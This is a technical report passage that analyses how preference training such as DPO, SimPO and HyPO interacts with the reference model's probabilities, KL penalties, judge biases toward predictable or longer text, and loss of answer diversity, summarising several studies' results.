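If preference training makes a model's own writing more predictable, it might also lead the model to rate predictable writing more highly when it acts as a judge. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this with the base, supervised fine-tuned (SFT) and DPO versions of two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, plus the final OLMo-2 version trained with reinforcement learning. The seven models generated 1,389 usable stories from ten prompts.

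As expected, the trained OLMo-2 models wrote stories that were 7–9% less surprising per token than the OLMo-2 base model's when scored by the other family's base model. For Zephyr, the drop was 24–25%. Almost all of the change in both families occurred during supervised fine-tuning.

To test the models as judges, the researchers showed each one 200 pairs of stories by the other family, in both orders, and recorded the probability it gave to each story being better. They then fitted this regression:

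probability of choosing story A = a + b × (difference in surprisal per token) + c × (difference in log length)

A negative b means that the judge prefers the more predictable story. Unlike the HelpSteer regression, this one controls for length.

| Judge | b | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | −0.057 | −0.12 to −0.01 |
| OLMo-2 after SFT | −0.048 | −0.11 to 0.01 |
| OLMo-2 after DPO | −0.064 | −0.16 to 0.03 |
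| OLMo-2 final | −0.069 | −0.18 to 0.03 |
| Zephyr base | 0.024 | −0.01 to 0.06 |
| Zephyr after SFT | 0.023 | −0.02 to 0.08 |
| Zephyr after DPO | 0.076 | −0.03 to 0.20 |

Training barely changed the OLMo-2 judges, and the Zephyr estimates moved the other way. Only the OLMo-2 base judge has an interval that excludes zero. It would favour the more predictable story by about 2.3 percentage points in an average pair, where the gap is 0.40 nats per token. For the same gap, the HelpSteer coefficient implies that human raters would favour the more predictable text by nearly 6 points, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

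With only ten prompts, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Its 95% upper bound on the shift towards predictable stories is 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs furthest apart. Each pair also compares stories from two different training stages, so a preference for predictable stories is hard to distinguish from a preference for the work of trained models. The researchers found no sign of the shift they were looking for, but because of this overlap they don't claim to know the direction of any judge's taste.

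Other preferences changed more with training. When asked which story was better, Zephyr judges increasingly favoured longer stories and OLMo-2 judges shorter ones. The wording of the question mattered even more. All seven judges reliably picked a story over a copy with its words scrambled when asked which was "better". When asked which was "more creative", the five trained judges did not do so reliably, and Zephyr's SFT model chose the scrambled version 87% of the time.

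These results don't contradict the earlier findings about GPT-4 and the Chatbot Arena judges. Those studies compared finished models with people, while this one compared models with their own earlier stages and used no human ratings in its main experiment. A bias toward predictable text could come from pretraining, or appear only in some models. Most of the judges in the two 2024 studies are several generations old, so their biases may not carry over to current judges.

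### Consequences for datasets labelled by models

When a judge favours predictable text, per-token ranking accuracy rises on the pairs it labels. GPT-4 showed this bias when judging news summaries, and if it judged chat responses the same way, its UltraFeedback labels are biased too. Nobody can yet correct for this, because the summary ratings don't measure the size of the bias for chat.

The distortion should be largest when the judge and the reference model belong to the same family. A Qwen judge, for example, may favour responses that a Qwen reference model rates as probable. The reference model's probabilities would then appear to match human preferences when they actually match the judge's. Scoring the pairs with a base model from another family would reduce the problem, although models trained on similar text will still agree to some extent. Having people relabel a few hundred of the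 pairs would measure the distortion directly.

A judge that favours both predictable and longer responses will raise per-token accuracy, but its preference for length will lower total accuracy, because longer responses usually have lower total probability. A preference for shorter responses, which the trained OLMo-2 models showed, will raise total accuracy. Two datasets with the same prompts and responses could therefore have quite different shares of misranked pairs just because different models labelled them.

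## What a KL penalty implies when the preferred response is improbable

Misranked pairs could matter in training because the KL penalty uses total log-probability. If the preferred response is e^48 times less probable than the rejected one under the reference model, it will usually remain less probable even after perfect training with a common penalty setting. But the trained model may still produce answers of the preferred kind almost every time. How often it does so depends on the combined probability of all such answers, and the probabilities of two exact strings are little evidence of that.

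### The best model under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, training looks for the model π with the highest average reward minus beta times its KL divergence from the reference model:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / ref(y))

Here r(y) is the reward of response y, π(y) and ref(y) are its probabilities under the trained model and the reference model, and the sums run over all possible responses. Both terms are averages over π, so they combine into one:

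J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / (ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)))

The quantities ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1, but dividing each by their sum, Z, gives a proper probability distribution:

π*(y) = ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

J(π) = β log Z − β × (KL divergence of π from π*)

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π* is optimal under this objective. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

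Z is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels when one compares two of them:

log(π*(A) / π*(B)) = log(ref(A) / ref(B)) + (r(A) − r(B)) / β

If A is the preferred response, the first term on the right is the reference margin. Training adds to this margin the difference in reward divided by beta.

Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving beta, so a value of beta means little without the scale of the rewards. The calculations below use the Bradley-Terry scale.

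### How much agreement it takes to flip a pair

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a share p of raters prefer A to B, then r(A) − r(B) = log(p / (1 − p)). Substituting this into the comparison gives a theorem that Chen and colleagues prove:

optimal odds = reference odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

The theorem also holds for DPO. DPO treats β log(π(y) / ref(y)), plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, as the reward of a response, and fits the differences between these rewards to the raters' choices. At a perfect fit, each difference equals log(p / (1 − p)), and rearranging gives the same formula.

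In the running example, the reference margin is −48 nats. If three in four raters prefer the longer response, the log-odds of that preference are log 3, or about 1.1. Dividing by a beta of 0.1 gives the preferred response a gain of 11 nats, which leaves it 37 nats behind and the pair still misranked. To flip the ranking, the log-odds would have to exceed 4.8, which requires about 99.2% of raters to agree.

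Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put the usual range of beta at 0.01 to 0.1. The choice within this range makes a big difference:

| Beta | Gain if 75% of raters agree | Agreement needed to flip a 48-nat gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 nats | 99.2% |
| 0.05 | 22 nats | 92% |
| 0.02 | 55 nats | 72% |
| 0.01 | 110 nats | 62% |

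Three in four is a realistic level of agreement. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% rate of disagreement between raters on HH-RLHF. If the same share p of raters were in the majority on every pair, two random raters would disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so a 37% rate implies a majority of about 75%. At a beta of 0.1, that majority offsets only about 12 extra tokens at 0.95 nats each.

For the VPN example from HH-RLHF, where the reference margin was −457.6 nats, even a beta of 0.01 would require 99% agreement.

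A pair flips at the beta where the two terms are equal, which is the difference in reward divided by the size of the reference gap. For the running example with 75% agreement, this is 1.1/48, or about 0.023. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested the same condition in a small simulation with two good answers, one with the higher reward and the other with the higher reference probability. According to the formula, the more probable answer under the trained model should switch at a beta of 0.132, and it did switch between 0.15 and 0.10.

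Chen and colleagues used the theorem to calculate how well perfectly trained models would rank the AlpacaFarm pairs over a range of betas. For three of four models, the median total ranking accuracy was 99% and the lowest was 90–91%. For Gemma-7B-IT, the median was 93% and the lowest was 67%. The actual trained models reached only 40–42%, so the objective's optimum can't explain most of their errors. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the DPO objective, which they find poorly suited to correcting even mild ranking errors in the reference model.

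These ideal figures may be too high, however. AlpacaFarm has four raters per pair, so once ties are excluded, the recorded agreement is either 75% or 100%. At 100%, the raters' odds are infinite, so the formula flips the pair however large the gap is. But four matching votes are weak evidence of true unanimity. If the real share behind such a vote were 90%, the gain at a beta of 0.1 would be 22 nats. Chen and colleagues similarly warn against treating one vote as a unanimous preference in datasets with a single rater.

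### Why a misranked pair need not matter

Suppose a user thanks the assistant, and the reference model replies with a short answer half the time and a long one half the time. One short answer, "You're welcome.", has a probability of 1%. Each long answer is e^48 times less probable than "You're welcome.", but there are about 3.5 × 10^22 of them, so together they have a total probability of 50%.

Now suppose that three raters in four prefer any long answer to any short one. At a beta of 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of every long answer against every short answer by 3^10, or 59,049. Long answers as a group started out as probable as short ones, so the trained model writes a long answer 99.998% of the time. Yet "You're welcome." is still e^37 times more probable than any particular long answer. On pairs that compare a long answer with this short one, the model's total ranking accuracy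 would be 0%, even though it almost always writes the kind of answer most raters prefer.

The KL penalty for this change is also small. The trained model gives each long answer very nearly twice its reference probability, so its KL divergence from the reference is about log 2, or 0.69 nats. At a beta of 0.1, the penalty is 0.07 points of reward, while the average reward rises by 0.55.

It may seem odd that the cost is so low when each long answer is so improbable. Splitting the penalty into two parts, as Slocum and colleagues do, explains why:

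KL divergence = cross-entropy with the reference − entropy of the trained model

The cross-entropy is the average of −log ref(y) over the trained model's responses, so it is high when the model writes improbable strings. The entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many strings. If N equally probable long answers share half the reference probability, each has a probability of 1/(2N). A model that writes only these answers, each equally often, has a cross-entropy of log 2N and an entropy of log N. Extra length increases N, which raises both terms by the same amount, so their difference, the KL divergence, stays at log 2.

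Confining the model to a kind of answer that makes up a share s of the reference model's output gives a KL divergence of −log s nats, or 6.9 nats if the reference writes that kind once in a thousand responses. With 75% agreement and a beta of 0.1, the trained model would write the preferred kind about half the time even if the reference wrote it only once in 59,000 responses.

The KL penalty keeps the model from learning a preference when the whole preferred kind of answer is rare under the reference model. A reference margin doesn't measure how rare that kind is. A better test would be to sample a few thousand responses from the reference model and count how many are of the preferred kind.

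This argument doesn't apply to answers with only one natural wording, such as the letter in a multiple-choice test, where a misranked pair does mean that the model is more likely to give the wrong answer. A search for the single most probable response would also still find the short reply, though chat assistants normally sample one token at a time. The calculation also assumes that every long answer gets the higher reward. A reward model can score any response, but DPO trains on a limited number of pairs, so the preference has to generalise from those to other answers of the same kind.

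### Average reward against average probability

Tan and colleagues derive their trade-off between average reward and average log-probability from the logarithm of the formula for π*:

log π*(y) = log ref(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

Over many responses drawn from π*, the left side averages close to minus the model's entropy H, so:

average log ref(y) + (average reward) / β ≈ log Z − H

The right-hand side is a constant, and by Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that the average over N sampled responses differs from it by more than ε is at most V/(Nε²), where V is the variance of log π*(y). Tan and colleagues also prove a bound for transformers that shrinks exponentially with N. At a beta of 0.1, if one large sample has an average reward 0.1 points higher than another, its average total log-probability should be about 1 nat lower.

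They first checked this with a toy model of 1,000 strings, tuned so that more probable strings tended to have higher rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.43. They then built 1,000 collections of 100,000 draws each. Among the collections that the trained model could plausibly produce, average reward and average log-probability had a correlation of −0.92. They found the same reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, with Llama 2.

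The theorem only partly explains the Llama 2 result. In a large sample from one unaltered model, average log-probability and average reward each normally settle near a fixed value, which leaves little room for a tradeoff between them. Tan and colleagues got a range of averages by changing the temperature and the sampling method, and higher temperatures gave lower average log-probability and higher average reward. But each setting samples from a different distribution, and the theorem's constant can differ between distributions, so the straight line across settings is partly an experimental finding.

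The trade-off also doesn't directly determine which response people prefer in a pair. It follows from how training combines the reward with the reference probability, so the proof works for almost any reward, including one that subtracts a point for every letter "e". The trade-off also concerns averages over large samples from a trained model, whereas a preference pair consists of two single responses, often from other sources.

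### The sharpening exponent

If raters like predictable text, the reward itself contains the reference model's log-probability, and training then counts that probability twice. Putting the reward formula from Zhang and colleagues into the optimum, with u(y) for true usefulness and α for typicality bias, gives:

π*(y) ∝ ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(u(y)/β)

Among equally useful responses, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to the reference probabilities raised to the power 1 + α/β. If α is positive, this exponent is above 1 and sharpens the distribution, shifting probability from improbable responses to probable ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that typicality therefore acts as a tie-breaker when many answers are equally good, as with jokes or stories, and that this helps explain why chat models repeat themselves.

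With their estimate of 0.57 for α and a beta of 0.1, the exponent would be 6.7, which is enormous. But that estimate is per token, and the formula uses totals. For responses of T tokens, a taste of strength α per nat per token is worth only α/T per nat of total log-probability, so the exponent should be:

1 + α / (βT)

For 200-token answers at a beta of 0.1, it is 1 + 0.57/20, or about 1.03. This correction is this report's own calculation, not the paper's.

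| Response length | Exponent at beta 0.1 | Exponent at beta 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 2.1 | 12.4 |
| 20 tokens | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| 60 tokens | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 200 tokens | 1.03 | 1.3 |

The sharpening could be strong for very short answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to name a US state, the models kept answering California and Texas, and a state's name is only a few tokens long. However, α comes from pairs of assistant answers in HelpSteer and may differ for one-word replies.

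Even with an exponent of 1.03, the preference for probable text can still be harmful in long answers, because kinds of answer matter more than single strings. Suppose the reference model writes conventional and unusual stories equally often, and they are equally useful and equally long, but the conventional ones have a per-token log-probability one standard deviation higher. In the HelpSteer regression, a difference of that size multiplied the odds of winning by 1.42. At a beta of 0.1, the optimal policy raises this factor to the tenth power, giving odds of about 33 to 1, so the model would write a conventional story 97% of the time. The corrected exponent gives about the same result, because even an exponent only slightly above 1 has a large effect when the gap in total log-probability is large. Zhang and colleagues' explanation therefore still holds after the correction, although their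 formula greatly overstates the sharpening between individual long responses.

A negative α would have the opposite effect, lowering the exponent below 1 so that the trained model spread its probability more evenly than the reference model does. If α equalled −β, with both in the same units, the reference probabilities would no longer affect the trained model. If α were lower still, the trained model would favor the responses least probable under the reference model, unless usefulness outweighed this.

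A preference for longer answers can look like a negative α when measured with total log-probability, even if nobody likes unpredictable text. In the running example, 75% agreement on a response that is 48 nats less probable corresponds to an α of about −0.023 per nat. At a beta of 0.1, the exponent is 0.77, which shrinks the 48-nat gap to 37. At a beta of 0.01, the exponent is −1.3, and the longer response becomes 62 nats more probable than the other. Chen and colleagues' theorem gives the same results.

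### Loss of diversity

The optimum also determines how varied a trained model's answers can be. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and 80% of raters prefer the first, a beta of 0.1 turns their 4 to 1 odds into 4^10 to 1. Slocum and colleagues point out that the model then gives the first answer 99.9999% of the time. Even a 60–40 split would become 98–2. Synonyms can lose their variety in the same way, even though raters barely prefer one to another and the variety was harmless.

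But two long answers seldom have equal reference probability. The 80% majority contributes 13.9 nats, which about 15 extra tokens at 0.9 nats each would cancel. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled two responses per prompt and computed the first one's share of the pair's combined probability under the reference model. With both Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the share was very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect that differences in length are the reason.

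Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse and warn that a model could ignore minority opinions completely. This is a danger for short answers. If someone asks for a drink and the reference model almost never suggests tea, a moderate preference for tea may not be enough to change that. For longer answers, their measurements don't show that any opinion has disappeared. Each opinion can be worded in very many ways, so one string's share of a pair's combined probability can be near 0 or 1 even when the reference model expresses both opinions equally often.

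Slocum et al. and Xiao et al. blame the KL penalty for these problems, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward causes the collapse and the penalty only counteracts it. They differ mostly in what they compare the trained model to. Compared with maximising reward alone, a stronger penalty preserves variety, because as beta approaches zero the optimum keeps only the responses with the highest reward. But the variety it preserves is the reference model's, which may not match the range of views among raters.

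*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that every response the reference model can write keeps a probability above zero. This guarantee is of little practical use when the probability is one in a million.

Another proposed remedy is to measure divergence differently. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) attributes the loss of diversity to the standard KL penalty, which tends to concentrate probability on a few modes, and offers several replacements. Xiao and colleagues show that the reference model's bias remains under a broad family of such replacements. GX-Chen and colleagues find that reversing the direction of the KL divergence doesn't guarantee variety either, and that the strength of the penalty and the sizes of the rewards matter more.

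Xiao and colleagues tried replacing the KL penalty with a reward for entropy. With an entropy weight of 1, the optimal policy gives each response y a probability proportional to e^(r(y)), so the odds between two responses match the raters' odds exactly. In practice, OPT-1.3B produced text with a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under the ordinary penalty. Meaningless strings far outnumber meaningful ones, and without a reference model, only the reward keeps their probability low.

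Xiao and colleagues' working version applies the entropy reward only to responses whose reference probability is above a threshold. It reduced the mismatch between the model's preferences and the reward model's by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. However, part of the mismatch may come from length, because it is measured by comparing pairs of strings. They also define the threshold on the probability of the whole response, which would exclude many good answers just because they are long.

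Slocum and colleagues weight the two parts of the penalty separately, with w on the entropy and β on the cross-entropy. The optimum is then proportional to ref(y)^(β/w) × e^(r(y)/w). Setting w to 2β halves every gap in log-probability, so the gap for the running pair would end at −18.5 nats instead of −37. The order of any two responses stays the same, but less probable kinds of answer appear more often. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF this way and asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor. The stories varied more than those from ordinary DPO, which often reused the same doctor's name. They also contained fewer garbled words than DPO's stories at a higher temperature.

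When several answers earn equal reward, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's odds between them at any beta. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random number, 1 or 2, with equal reward for each. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the base model already favored. The optimal policy would do this only if the base model almost never wrote 2, so the training process probably contributed to the collapse.

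Their remedy raises the reward of good answers that the reference model finds improbable, by just enough to make all good answers equally probable at the optimum. In the notation above, it sets α to −β among the good answers. Many of the runs with it produced 1 and 2 about equally often. The gains were smaller on creative questions, where the average number of distinct kinds of answer was 3.9 with a standard method and 4.1 or 4.6 with the remedy, depending on the direction of the KL divergence. The standard errors were about 0.25.

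This remedy could have the side effect of favoring long responses. If both responses in the running example counted as good, the longer one would receive 4.8 more points of reward at a beta of 0.1, only because it is less probable. Making all good strings equally probable gives most of the total probability to whichever kind is most numerous, and there are far more long answers than short ones.

It may be simpler to start from a reference model that already has the right variety. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured how often a model's independent answers coincide or how closely they resemble each other. On survey questions, three of four instruction-tuned models scored 1.6 to 2.9 times as high as people did, meaning their answers were less varied. On programming problems, some models were less varied than human programmers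 and others more so. Supervised fine-tuning on enough human answers brought all four models close to the human level on the surveys, and closer to it on the programming problems. Later preference training could still reduce that variety, but among equally rewarded answers, the optimum under a KL penalty would keep the reference model's proportions.

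## Experiments with direct preference optimization and its reference model

DPO usually doesn't correct misranked pairs, in which the preferred response is less probable than the rejected one. Its loss falls as the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one than it was under the reference model, and most of that decrease can happen while the preferred response is still less probable. Several teams have changed the loss, the reference model or the training pairs to correct more rankings. Modest corrections have often come with better answers, but in some runs the answers got worse while the rankings kept improving.

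### What the DPO loss rewards

For one preference pair, the loss is:

loss = −log σ(β × (current margin − reference margin))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), and the current margin is the preferred response's total log-probability minus the rejected one's under the model being trained. Training starts from the reference model, so the current margin initially equals the reference margin, and every pair has a loss of log 2, or 0.693, whether or not the reference model ranks it correctly.

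After that, the loss depends only on how much the margin improves over the reference. In the running example, the reference margin is −48 nats. If training raises the current margin to −37, the improvement is 11 nats, and at a beta of 0.1 the loss falls to 0.287. A pair that started at +48 and rose to +59 would have the same loss.

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) evaluated DPO-trained models on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. After DPO with a beta of 0.1, a fine-tuned Mistral 7B model gave the preferred response a higher probability relative to the rejected one than the reference model did in 71.8% of pairs, but it gave the preferred response the higher total probability in only 49.5%. For Tulu 2 7B, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, the figures were 77.3% and 46.2%.

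The improvement can also come from either response. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that a model can minimise the loss by pushing the rejected response's probability towards zero, whatever happens to the preferred one. Suppose the preferred response in the running example falls from −108 to −112 nats and the rejected one from −60 to −75. The margin is again −37 and the loss 0.287, but both responses are now less probable. The lost probability goes to other responses, which no rater has compared.

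Bounded-DPO replaces the current model's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of the current and reference models' probabilities. With an equal mixture, lowering the rejected response's probability can contribute at most log 2 (0.69 nats) of improvement, so any further improvement must come from the preferred response. For a single pair whose loss falls at every step, the preferred response provably keeps at least half of its reference probability.

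### How low the loss must go to correct a pair

Chen and colleagues prove that when the reference model favors the rejected response by c nats, the trained model ranks the pair correctly if and only if its loss is at or below −log σ(βc). The ranking changes when the trained model makes the two responses equally probable, which is an improvement of exactly c nats over the reference model, and any larger margin for the preferred response gives a lower loss.

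| Rejected response ahead by | Loss needed at beta 0.1 | Loss needed at beta 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 0.644 | 0.688 |
| 10 nats | 0.313 | 0.644 |
| 48 nats | 0.008 | 0.482 |
| 457.6 nats | 1.3 × 10^−20 | 0.010 |

A loss of 0.008 means the model assigns a 99.2% probability to a rater choosing the preferred response. That is far too high if a quarter of raters disagree. On new pairs with 75% agreement, no model can reach an average loss below 0.56. A model that reaches 0.008 on pairs with this level of agreement has probably memorised the recorded labels.

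A smaller beta makes the required loss much easier to reach, but the model still has to move the margin by 48 nats.

Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO that trains the model to exceed the reference model's margin on every pair by a fixed amount, 1/(2τ), where τ sets the strength of the constraint. With τ at 0.1, that amount is 5 nats, so the pair that the reference model misranks by 48 nats would still be misranked by 43 after perfect training.

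### Training runs on HH-RLHF

Chen and colleagues tested how often DPO corrects pairs by training GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF, with three random seeds each. They first fine-tuned each model and searched for good training settings, then tracked 1,000 of the training pairs during DPO. They trained the two smaller models for five epochs (passes through the data) and Llama for one.

In the Pythia-2.8B run that the paper describes in detail, fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs were ranked correctly by the point of lowest validation loss. The loss fell steadily and the margins rose, even on most pairs that stayed misranked. Total ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit, as one would expect if the late corrections came from memorising. In all three model families, most of the pairs that the trained model ranked correctly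 were ones that the reference model had already ranked correctly.

These runs used one dataset, but Liu and colleagues found similar results on UltraFeedback. Before DPO, their Mistral and Tulu models gave the preferred response the higher total probability in only 43.5% and 43.9% of pairs, so fine-tuned models can misrank most pairs even when GPT-4 supplied the labels. Three epochs of DPO at a beta of 0.1 raised accuracy by 6 percentage points for Mistral and 2 for Tulu.

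### The fading gradient and HyPO

Yuan and colleagues explain the lack of corrections by looking at how hard the loss pushes on each pair. The gradient is proportional to a weight:

weight = σ(−β × (current margin − reference margin))

Every pair starts training with a weight of 0.5. In their example, beta is 1, the reference margin is −3 and training has raised the current margin to −1. This improvement of 2 reduces the weight to σ(−2), or 0.119. The pair has lost most of its weight even though the model still ranks it wrongly, which they call premature satisfaction.

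The proposed fix, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), replaces a negative reference margin with zero and otherwise leaves DPO unchanged. In the example, the weight becomes σ(1), or 0.731, and stays above 0.5 until the model ranks the pair correctly.

How much this matters depends on beta. The table gives the weight at the start of training and when the ranking flips.

| Reference margin | Beta | DPO weight, start to flip | HyPO weight, start to flip |
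|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 0.50 to 0.05 | 0.95 to 0.50 |
| −48 | 0.1 | 0.50 to 0.008 | 0.99 to 0.50 |
| −48 | 0.01 | 0.50 to 0.38 | 0.62 to 0.50 |
| −457.6 | 0.01 | 0.50 to 0.01 | 0.99 to 0.50 |

Yuan and colleagues used a beta of 0.01 in their most direct comparison of DPO and HyPO. At that setting, DPO's gradient barely shrinks on a pair with a 48-nat gap, so premature satisfaction can't be the main reason such pairs stay misranked. HyPO's additional gradient goes mostly to pairs with gaps of hundreds of nats, and in many of those the preferred response is probably much longer.

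In that comparison, they trained the same fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback for one epoch with each method. HyPO raised total ranking accuracy on held-out pairs from 55.9% to 60.4%, and its answers beat DPO's in 55.9% of head-to-head comparisons. They also tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on about 800 questions. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for GPT-4's bias toward longer answers. With a question set this size, chance alone can easily shift a win rate by a point or two.

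| Training method, from Llama-3-8B base | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% | 21.9% |
| DPO plus fine-tuning on preferred responses | 26.1% | 21.9% |
| Ignoring negative reference margins only | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| The same, with an extra target margin | 29.3% | 27.1% |
| The same, with a stronger reference instead | 33.2% | 32.5% |
| Full HyPO, with both | 34.7% | 33.6% |
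| SimPO | 30.7% | 26.2% |

The method's central idea, clipping the margins, accounts for 4.5 of the 10.4 points that the full method gains over DPO on the length-controlled measure. Most of the rest comes from using a stronger reference model, one already trained with SimPO. Because the full method also benefits from SimPO's training, its lead over SimPO is hard to attribute to clipping, which on its own does slightly worse than SimPO.

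The full method beat DPO and SimPO in every other setting that Yuan and colleagues tried, including HelpSteer2, which uses human ratings. Its length-controlled win rate there was 22.3%, compared with 16.2% for DPO. HyPO takes no longer to run than DPO.

Two results are reasons for caution about HyPO. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the raw win rate rose from 31.4% with DPO to 47.9% with full HyPO, but the length-controlled rate rose only from 35.1% to 38.9%, which suggests that the answers got longer. HyPO did well on average across six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, but on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 74.8% to 70.3%, while DPO lowered it only to 73.5%.

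Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO has a problem with wrong labels. If a rater picked the worse response and the reference model gives the better one a higher probability, HyPO ignores that difference and trains harder on the wrong label.

### Training without a reference model

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drop the reference model altogether and compare the two responses per token:

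loss = −log σ(β × (preferred per-token log-probability − rejected per-token log-probability) − m)

The constant m is the target margin by which the preferred response's score should exceed the rejected one's. Because the loss uses per-token scores, beta is much larger than in DPO. Beta values of 2 to 2.5 worked well, with m between 0.5 and 1.5.

SimPO drops the reference model because a chat model generates text without it. In SimPO's experiments, after DPO training, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO directly trains the model to give the preferred response the higher average.

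It can still leave a pair misranked by total probability. With beta at 2 and m at 1, the model reaches the target when the preferred response leads by 0.5 nats per token. Suppose training moves the responses in the running example to −0.7 and −1.2 nats per token. That meets the target, but the totals are −84 and −72 nats, so the preferred response still trails by 12 nats.

Meng and colleagues report that replacing DPO with SimPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 21.5% for Mistral-7B, and from 26.8% to 32.1% for its instruction-tuned version. Scores barely changed on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers to 80 questions on a ten-point scale.

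When Yuan and colleagues repeated the Mistral-7B comparison, DPO scored 22.6% and SimPO 27.3%. SimPO again scored higher, but the two teams' DPO scores differ by 7.5 points, more than the gap between the methods in either study. Some of the published differences between methods may therefore depend on how carefully each team tuned DPO.

SimPO also saves memory because it doesn't need to load a reference model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the saving at 70–140 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model, but warns that SimPO can be less stable than DPO in aggressive training. Meng and colleagues found that their models stayed close to the starting point even without a KL penalty. They attribute this to a small learning rate, varied training data, and language models' general resistance to forgetting. Training for longer or on narrower data might not give the same result.

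### Stronger and updated references

A reference model that already ranks more pairs correctly makes DPO more demanding. Suppose the reference is a stronger model with a margin of +10 on the running pair, while the model in training starts at −48. The loss then starts at 5.8 instead of 0.693, and the gradient remains strong until the trained model's margin gets close to +10.

But this also pulls the model towards one other than its starting point, which may not suit it. Liu and colleagues tried two stronger models as references and found that they helped only when they were similar to the model being trained, perhaps in architecture or pretraining data. *sDPO* (2024) found that the best reference for two Mistral-based 7B models was another 7B model already trained with DPO, which beat a more capable 70B model. The paper's own method splits the preference data into stages and uses the model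 from each stage as the reference for the next.

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) goes further and updates the reference model during training. Its method, TR-DPO, either replaces the reference with the current model at fixed intervals or repeatedly blends the current model's weights into it. Each full replacement resets every pair's loss to 0.693 and its gradient weight to 0.5, so the gradient doesn't stay small for long.

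According to the formula for the best model under a KL penalty, one round of perfect training with 75% agreement and a beta of 0.1 adds 11 nats to the margin. If the result of each round becomes the next reference, five rounds raise the running pair's margin from −48 to +7. One round at a beta of 0.02 would give the same margin. So updating the reference corrects rankings by letting the model move further from the original, although doing this gradually may be safer in practice. The TR-DPO paper reported higher scores for its methods than for the ordinary versions at the same KL divergence from the original model.

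In Yuan and colleagues' benchmarks, TR-DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 31.8% on Llama-3-8B, slightly above SimPO and well above DPO. On Mistral-7B it scored 24.9%, below SimPO and only about two points above DPO.

### Choosing pairs by their reference probability

*Clear Preferences Leave Traces* changes the training data rather than the loss. It keeps only pairs whose responses differ by some minimum in per-token log-probability under the reference model, regardless of which response is more probable. On two Llama 3 models, DPO on the selected pairs raised MT-Bench scores by 0.40 points with 31% of the data and by 0.14 points with 57%. Mistral-7B gained 0.17 points with 70% of the data and almost nothing with less. Scores improved most in coding, mathematics and reasoning.

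With 80 questions and no error bars, the smaller gains could be luck. The selected pairs may also be unusual. About half of the dataset passed a threshold of one nat per token, which is a big difference between two fluent answers, so many pairs may include a very short or garbled response. But the selection keeps both confidently misranked and confidently correct pairs, and training on the mixture did no harm, which counts against the idea that misranked pairs are simply bad data.

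*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters to write code, varying only the rejected responses. The preferred responses were GPT-4o's tested solutions and the rejected ones were programs that failed at least one test, so the labels are much more reliable than a single rater's opinion. Models performed better when the rejected programs came from smaller models than when they were the trained model's own failures. The 7B model tended to score higher after training when the rejected programs were less probable under the reference model, with a correlation of −0.97 between the programs' average per-token log-probability and the model's test score.

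Programs from smaller and larger models differ in many ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled version of the experiment. One source model wrote eight failed programs per prompt, and either the less probable or the more probable ones served as rejected responses for training a 14B student. The researchers kept only prompts where the less and more probable programs passed the same share of tests and had nearly equal lengths. With programs from a 1.5B model, the student solved 63.1% of new problems after training with less probable rejected programs and 61.9% with more probable ones.

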